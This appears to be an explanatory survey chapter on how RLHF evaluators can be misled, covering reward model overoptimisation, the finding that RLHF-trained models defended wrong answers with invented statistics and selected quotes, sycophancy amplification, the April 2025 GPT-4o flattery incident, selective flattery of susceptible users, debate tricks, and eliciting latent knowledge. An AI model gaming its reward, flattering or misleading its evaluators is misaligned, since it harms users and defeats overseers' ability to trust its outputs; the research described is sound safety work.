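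People can agree that an answer breaks a rule and still think the rule is wrong. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance can impose a narrow set of values, usually the developers' own. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers'. Written principles also conflict with one another, and someone has to decide which takes priority. For example, when a user is in crisis, respecting their wishes may mean continuing the conversation, while preventing harm may mean urging them to call for help.

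Deliberation lets evaluators explain their reasons and perhaps change their minds. Researchers have built AI systems to assist with this, including the Habermas machine, a mediator that helps groups find shared positions. Jafari and colleagues doubt that deliberation would have worked for their psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists, but they did not test this. The psychiatrists discussed practice ratings before they began but never met to discuss the answers they disagreed about. Discussion could at least have uncovered the gap in the boundaries scale.

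All these methods depend on whom the developer asks. If 60% of the evaluators prefer A but only 45% of users do, a reward model trained on the evaluators' choices will favour A against the wishes of most users. Weighting the votes to match the users would correct this, but for a mental health chatbot it is not obvious that users' votes should decide. Patients, carers and peer-support workers know things that psychiatrists don't, and Jafari and colleagues expect that including them would increase disagreement. Li adds that nurses and physicians may have different priorities, and that pooling their ratings hides the difference. Taking part also requires time and effort, and Li warns that communities without the means to organise may end up with less influence than those with them.

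## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

A developer can use the same reward model to compare two finished chatbots by scoring their answers, or to train a chatbot until its answers score higher. Training needs far more accurate scores because it searches for the answers that score best, and some of those score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's answers about medicines accurately, except for the one in a hundred that is wrong but so reassuring that it outscores every correct answer. These answers barely affect the chatbot's average score, so the reward model still works as a measure. But if the developer has the chatbot write 100 answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-n sampling), the chance of keeping a wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 answers, it is over 99%. Reinforcement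 learning has a similar effect. If the reassuring answers score one point above the rest and the drift penalty λ is 0.1, the best policy gives them more than 99% of the time.

Whether developers can find a reward model's mistake by asking people depends on where the mistake came from. If the model learned evaluators' judgements badly, a person who reads an answer it wrongly scored highly will reject that answer. If the evaluators made the mistake and the model learned it from them, people will approve of the answer too.

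### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from the reward model's own mistakes. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced the human with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised against the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

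The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the policy's average drift. Drift here is the quantity log(π(y) / π₀(y)) from the drift penalty, averaged over the new policy's answers. The gain in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

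The constant α sets how fast the answers improve at the start, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, choosing the best of 4 answers gains 0.61, the best of 40 gains 0.83, the best of 1,000 gains 0.66, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

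Random errors in the scores would not produce this fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise that varies as much as quality does, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length had stopped improving them.

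Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked after almost the same drift as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues note that none of their policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warn that the curve may not hold for systems that can. The experiment also leaves out evaluators' mistakes, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

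*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and an average drift of at most K, no method can gain more than

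σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling, so allowing more drift doesn't help when there are too few comparisons to support it, and vice versa. Because the number of comparisons enters as a logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. To double the drift that the data can support, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons.

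Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable true score grew in line with √(log M), which explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, even when random errors had changed a third of the labels. With the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows slowly. The labels again came from a model, and the researchers name human preferences as something still to test.

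### An experiment on misleading evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for mistakes that human evaluators share. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program.

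For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from the Chatbot Arena site, and the other on human judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

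Thirty-five people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
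| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the models got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. After training, the models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selected quotations, and kept their arguments consistent. Before training, their arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

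When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but it doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF uses rewards this poor.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the earlier paper's evidence is not valid. In the published code, they found that the model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, so the model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward models saw none of the story and couldn't tell whether an answer was right. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

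They then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Both it and the reward model saw the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setting it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. Guessing would give 50%.

The re-test covered only one of the three settings, and nobody judged the new answers, so it doesn't show whether the wrong ones had become more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They report that "reward hacking" disappeared, meaning that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. By that definition, a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat isn't reward hacking, yet Wen and colleagues described something close to this. The programming result may also be more reliable than the re-tested one. About a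 third of the programming prompts were cut short too, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately hid the story from the reward model because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. The reply defends a narrower claim than their original paper made. The experiment is poor evidence that RLHF misleads people by default, but it is reasonable evidence of what RLHF does when nothing in the reward depends on the truth and a model can only score better by sounding right. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted for evaluators who see only part of what happened.

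### How a slight taste for agreement grows

Evaluators may also like an answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimisation does with such a preference. They consider prompts in which the user has expressed a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under the best policy for a given reward model,

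new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. As before, r is an answer's score and λ is the strength of the drift penalty.

If evaluators pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score will be about 0.2 higher. With λ at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with about 65% afterward. The increase depends on how consistent the chatbot's answers were before training. If it had reliably given the correct facts and agreed only 1% of the time, the figure would rise only to about 7%.

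A reward model that favours correction on average can still make a chatbot more sycophantic. In a hypothetical case, correcting answers all score 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except for one agreeing answer in a hundred that is charming enough to score 2. With a strong drift penalty (λ = 1), training reduces agreement from 20% to 9%. With a weak one (λ = 0.1), agreement rises to 98%, because the chatbot now gives mostly charming answers. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would expect a weaker one to reduce agreement further.

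To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a simulated user suggest a wrong answer to a factual question or challenge the chatbot's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the chatbot more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so more optimisation moved answers towards the truth on most prompts.

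The researchers also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A paid rater who doesn't share a user's misconception has less reason to reward an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has tested this conjecture. If it is true, ratings from users are riskier than ratings from third parties, even though users know more about their own needs.

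### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

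The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so how much they contributed is unknown.

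OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Automatic evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and had not been looking for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the evaluation and trial results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

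The user trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the training, so it was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. It measured thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that learned to flatter from those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. The testers' unease was stronger evidence than their small number suggested, because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

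OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thinks using such data at all is risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong, according to a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

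### What flattering answers do to people

Users' ratings would be a safer guide if people came to dislike flattery, or if it did them no harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges thought the narrator was wrong, then saw an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments answered all questions on a seven-point scale.

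| Effect of the sycophantic version | Written quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The effects went in the same direction for real conflicts but were smaller, as one would expect when people already know the other side of the story. One reason may be that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view.

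The 9% is modest, but by Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues also measured sycophancy in 11 leading chatbots. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. When users described actions such as deceiving someone or harming themselves, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time, counting only answers that took a clear position. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and finds that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

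These figures may be high partly because the human answers came from Reddit and advice columnists, who may be harsher than a friend would be. The experiments measured people's stated intentions right after one conversation, so they don't show how many people then failed to apologize. Newer models have since replaced the 11 tested, and developers have had reason to work on this fault.

### Influence on the people who judge

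A chatbot that flatters everyone is easy to notice, but training on user ratings can also favour one that flatters only the users who reward flattery. This could happen if 5% of users give flattery a thumbs up 90% of the time and frank advice 50% of the time, while everyone else prefers frank advice by 60% to 40%.

| Policy | The 5% | Everyone else | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 50% | 60% | 59.5% |
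| Flatters everyone | 90% | 40% | 42.5% |
| Flatters only the 5% | 90% | 60% | 61.5% |

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, frankness easily earns the most approval. If something in the conversation reveals who likes flattery, flattering only those users earns more, and training will produce that policy given enough data. Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis allows for this because it treats everything said earlier in a conversation as part of the prompt, so agreement can rise in some conversations while it falls in others. A system that remembers its users has more information about what they like, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

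Testing on typical users would make such a policy look good. A developer who read 20 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no flattery, and would probably see no more than two examples. Average ratings would improve. Finding the problem requires comparing how the chatbot treats different people who ask the same thing.

Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF misled anyone in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but they take the danger from users' ratings more seriously. They say that optimising for user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. Paid raters judge conversations that are not about them, so a policy can't raise its score by exploiting their hopes or loneliness, but these feelings do affect users' ratings. Many ordinary users are persuadable. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of sycophancy hardly changed when they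 accounted for people's personality, background and attitude to AI.

The participants also left the conversation more certain that they were right and more trusting of the chatbot. Any ratings they gave afterward would reflect those changes. The result that unlimited comparisons reveal what an evaluator wants assumes that the policy does not alter the evaluator's choices, but here it did.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of research in psychology and economics to argue that people do not normally have a fixed list of preferences that their choices merely reveal. After choosing between two options, for example, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their original preference was weak. Tools and media also change what people notice and so what they come to want. An AI system that someone uses daily for years will help shape what that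 person wants, whether or not its developers intend it.

If a system can change what its users prefer, their approval becomes a poor way to choose between systems. Suppose 60% of people prefer frank advice at first, but 60% prefer flattery after a year with a flattering chatbot. A developer would correctly find that most users were content with whichever version it offered, so it couldn't use their approval to decide which chatbot to build.

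Kanwal and Tran propose that developers manage how a system affects people's preferences over time, as well as satisfying their current preferences. They want any changes to rest on true beliefs, to happen without manipulation, and to be ones people would endorse on reflection. Schools and public health campaigns also try to change what people want, so influence alone can't be the objection. The paper offers a framework but no experiments, and it leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because a person's endorsement on reflection is another human judgement that a system could influence.

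### What the defences achieve

The oldest defence is the drift penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it only had the effect of stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the penalty raised the policy's score from the reward model but left its gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues caution that other settings might give a different result. Stopping early is still worthwhile if the developer knows when to stop, which requires a measure of quality other than the score used in training. Without one, the developer can get a rough idea of how much drift is too much from Aouad and colleagues' rule that drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

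Another option is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. If five models each have a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. But if they overrate it because evaluators did, adding models doesn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The title of one paper they list, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

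When evaluators label the policy's latest answers during training, the reward model learns to score the unfamiliar answers that cause the fall in the curve. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with new labels for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run peaks at a gain of 1.36, and covering the same distance in two rounds would gain 2.30. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. The formula assumes that every round behaves like the first and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

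Collecting fresh labels during training can also amplify evaluators' mistakes. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that the policy determines which answers people compare. If evaluators overrate confident prose, a policy that has begun to write confidently will get more and more labels in its favour. They propose training against the worst case, assuming that the true probability of each choice may differ from the observed one by up to ρ. They prove that, for the simplified policies they study, this amounts to adding a penalty that grows with ρ and with how strongly the policy has come to favour one answer over another. The proof does not yet show how much the method would help a chatbot.

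To reduce sycophancy, a developer can subtract points from answers that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is λ log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with evaluators who lean 55 to 45, a deduction of 0.2 points keeps agreement at 20%. They have not trained a model this way, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method depends on a detector that recognises agreement. Because the detector's output affects the reward, a chatbot might learn to endorse a belief through emphasis and omission, which would be hard to distinguish from neutrality.

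The simplest remedy is to give user ratings less weight. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o removed the behaviour users had complained about, but it reversed every change in the update, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Giving ratings less weight would also lose information, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes. Changing when people give their ratings may preserve more of that information. In a shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on feedback that took account of outcomes left far fewer customers with regrets.

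### How serious the problem is

Wen and colleagues worry that RLHF, which developers use to keep AI systems under control, might lead people to believe that they are in control when they are not. They cite *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, whose work in 2017 helped to make RLHF popular. Future systems might become so good at seeming correct that people lose control without noticing, and on this view sycophancy is a mild early case of the same problem.

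Developers can plausibly manage the problem. The overoptimisation curve is smooth and has a peak, so a developer with an independent measure of quality can stop optimising near the peak, and better reward models move it further out. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward favoured correcting the user. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full text, training produced accuracy instead of persuasion. OpenAI withdrew its faulty update within days. Each of these failures had an identifiable, fixable cause, such as missing information, a badly weighted reward or an omitted test.

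This evidence is limited to failures that someone could recognise. The experiments used questions with known answers or a gold model to check against, and GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough for users to notice. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand are human evaluators too, and will miss whatever their evaluators missed. Gao and colleagues warn that their curve may break down for systems able to manipulate the reward on purpose, and evidence from small models can't settle how such systems will behave. Much depends on whether developers can keep a test of quality that training doesn't influence, and whether people can still carry it out when the work is too difficult for them to judge unaided.

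## Helping evaluators judge what they cannot judge alone

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and the right help can make it easier still. For example, someone who would not think to check whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner can recognise the danger when shown the right page of a pharmacy reference. Research on scalable oversight builds on this by looking for methods that help people judge work they could not judge well alone. The help usually comes from an AI model, which may be wrong or may have learned to persuade.

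Any such method has to do better than just trusting the model. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual knowledge questions correctly if they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes.

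Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew the model was usually right but not always. In one, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

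### Model-written critiques

An evaluator who receives an answer with a critique decides which of the alleged faults are real and how much they matter. Checking these specific claims is easier than searching for errors. The method fails when the critic misses the important fault, or invents one that the evaluator can't rule out.

Critics that list more faults tend to find more real ones but also invent more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

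AI reviews of scientific papers can help evaluators, but checking them takes time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, although its individual criticisms were less often correct. In a 2025 test on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's alleged errors were among the known ones. At that rate, a reader would need to check about 16 allegations to find one known error. Newer models may do better, but the reader's time still limits how useful a long critique can be.

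### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to recognise flaws that a debater has pointed out, not find them alone. The method depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones.

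Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In two recent experiments, people gave their answers before and after receiving help.

| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
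| Unfamiliar science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The models, both GPT-4o, cited sources and answered the judges' questions. By the end, debate had a ten-percentage-point advantage over the single adviser.

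When the single adviser in consultancy argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person ended up right only 49.3% of the time. When it argued for the right answer to someone who was mistaken, it changed their mind 74.7% of the time. People's confidence after consultancy was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, which measures the average squared error of stated probabilities, was 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. After debate it was 0.231, only slightly better than that baseline.

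For the science questions, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words, and each person judged one debate. The debate group's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, but it started below 50%, so even random guessing after the debate would have raised it. About 53 of 92 final answers were correct with debate, compared with 39 of 80 with the single adviser, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The COVID-19 experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate is better than a single adviser.

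Carro and colleagues also combined people's verdicts. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, compared with about 61% for single judges in the same data. If people's errors were independent, a majority vote of three judges would be right about 67% of the time, so the judges probably shared some errors. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards didn't help. Filtering by confidence helped more, since judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. A developer could keep those verdicts and send the rest for closer checking.

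Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where outvoted judges gave in 18.7% of the time when right and 25.8% when wrong.

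### When debaters use tricks

Training debaters to win would also teach them any trick that works on judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four tricks: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, and placing favourable information early to anchor the judge. Two models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of the tricks. They kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and none away from it.

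Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A suspect's share of the guilty verdicts would therefore be about 17 points higher when his accuser used a trick than when the other side did. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The longer arguments included an extra reason, which might legitimately persuade someone.

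Choosing the most effective tricks may inflate the result, though training would select for effective tricks too. A more important limit is that only one debater used them. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, and the tricks would harm debate most where they work better for the wrong answer.

### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on the judge's verdicts. A model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and another copy of it argued that each solution was wrong. A weaker model, acting as judge, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the rest, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

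Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed close to the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

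The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from giving fuller explanations that might have helped. The experiment used no human judges, and people may have different weaknesses.

Even with a debate to read, weak judges often accept wrong answers. In 14 of 20 settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. Accepting wrong answers is especially harmful in training because it rewards the policy for its mistakes.

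### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Another way to help evaluators is to split a large question into smaller ones, have them judge each, and combine the results with a fixed rule. This fails if the smaller questions leave out something important, or if small errors add up. If an evaluator has a 99% chance of judging each of 20 questions correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging them all correctly is about 82%.

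Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers, then compared different ways of helping people judge the 280 on which the assistant was least confident.

Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. A one-round debate, which showed people a full case for each verdict, prevented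 them from relying too much on the assistant but didn't make them more accurate. They may have ignored the assistant.

After the pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, significantly lowered their accuracy. Assistance that helps beginners can therefore make skilled evaluators less accurate, so developers would have to keep testing it as evaluators improve.

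### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the robot-hand experiment, the system may have had an accurate internal estimate of the ball's position even when the camera angle misled the evaluators. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report such information truthfully when the evaluator cannot check the report. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a 2021 report.

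Developers could train a "reporter" on questions whose answers people already know. Suppose they have 10,000 videos of grasps filmed from an angle that shows clearly whether the hand is holding the ball. A reporter that reads the system's internal estimate can answer correctly every time, but so can one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two differ only on videos that mislead people. Adding more videos from the clear angle would not distinguish them, and if evaluators also labelled misleading videos, training on their mistaken labels would favour the reporter that predicts people's answers.

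A second camera would expose some of these mistakes. Training on the corrected labels would penalise a reporter that predicts what someone with one camera would say, but not one that predicts what someone with two would say. That reporter would still give wrong answers when both cameras mislead. Better access therefore reduces the number of cases in which people can be fooled, but does not show that the reporter is truthful in the rest.

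Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal activity. But a probe needs labelled examples, so one meant to detect truth may instead learn to detect what people believe. Tests of deception address a narrower problem. They can compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers when there is no incentive to lie, but they would miss a model that always gives the answers its evaluators expect. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner still classed eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, unlike failures that public benchmarks can measure (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

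### AI feedback as a substitute

AI feedback is cheap, fast and often more accurate than feedback from ordinary human raters. On the full set of sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote.

Human raters still improved accuracy where the AI was unsure. On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Jain and colleagues used human votes for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. With quotations to help the raters, it reached 91.3%. Some of the last gain may come from practice. The aided raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, and a later combination with practised but unaided raters reached 90.3%.

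This division of work depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, because nobody checks its confident verdicts. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models like themselves. The earlier experiment on users' corrections found that AI judges could miss genuine repairs.

An AI judge's errors are particularly risky if the system being trained shares them. If both treat occasional ibuprofen as safe with a blood thinner, the judge will approve the dangerous answer and training will reinforce it. Using several judges with the same weights or training data may not help.

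### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Evaluators can use a small set of trusted human labels to estimate the error in a larger set of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers a new chatbot's answers to the old one's in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. People then judge 1,000 similar comparisons and prefer the new chatbot in 60% of them, while the AI prefers it in 68% of the same ones. The AI's figure is eight points too high on this sample, and subtracting eight points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

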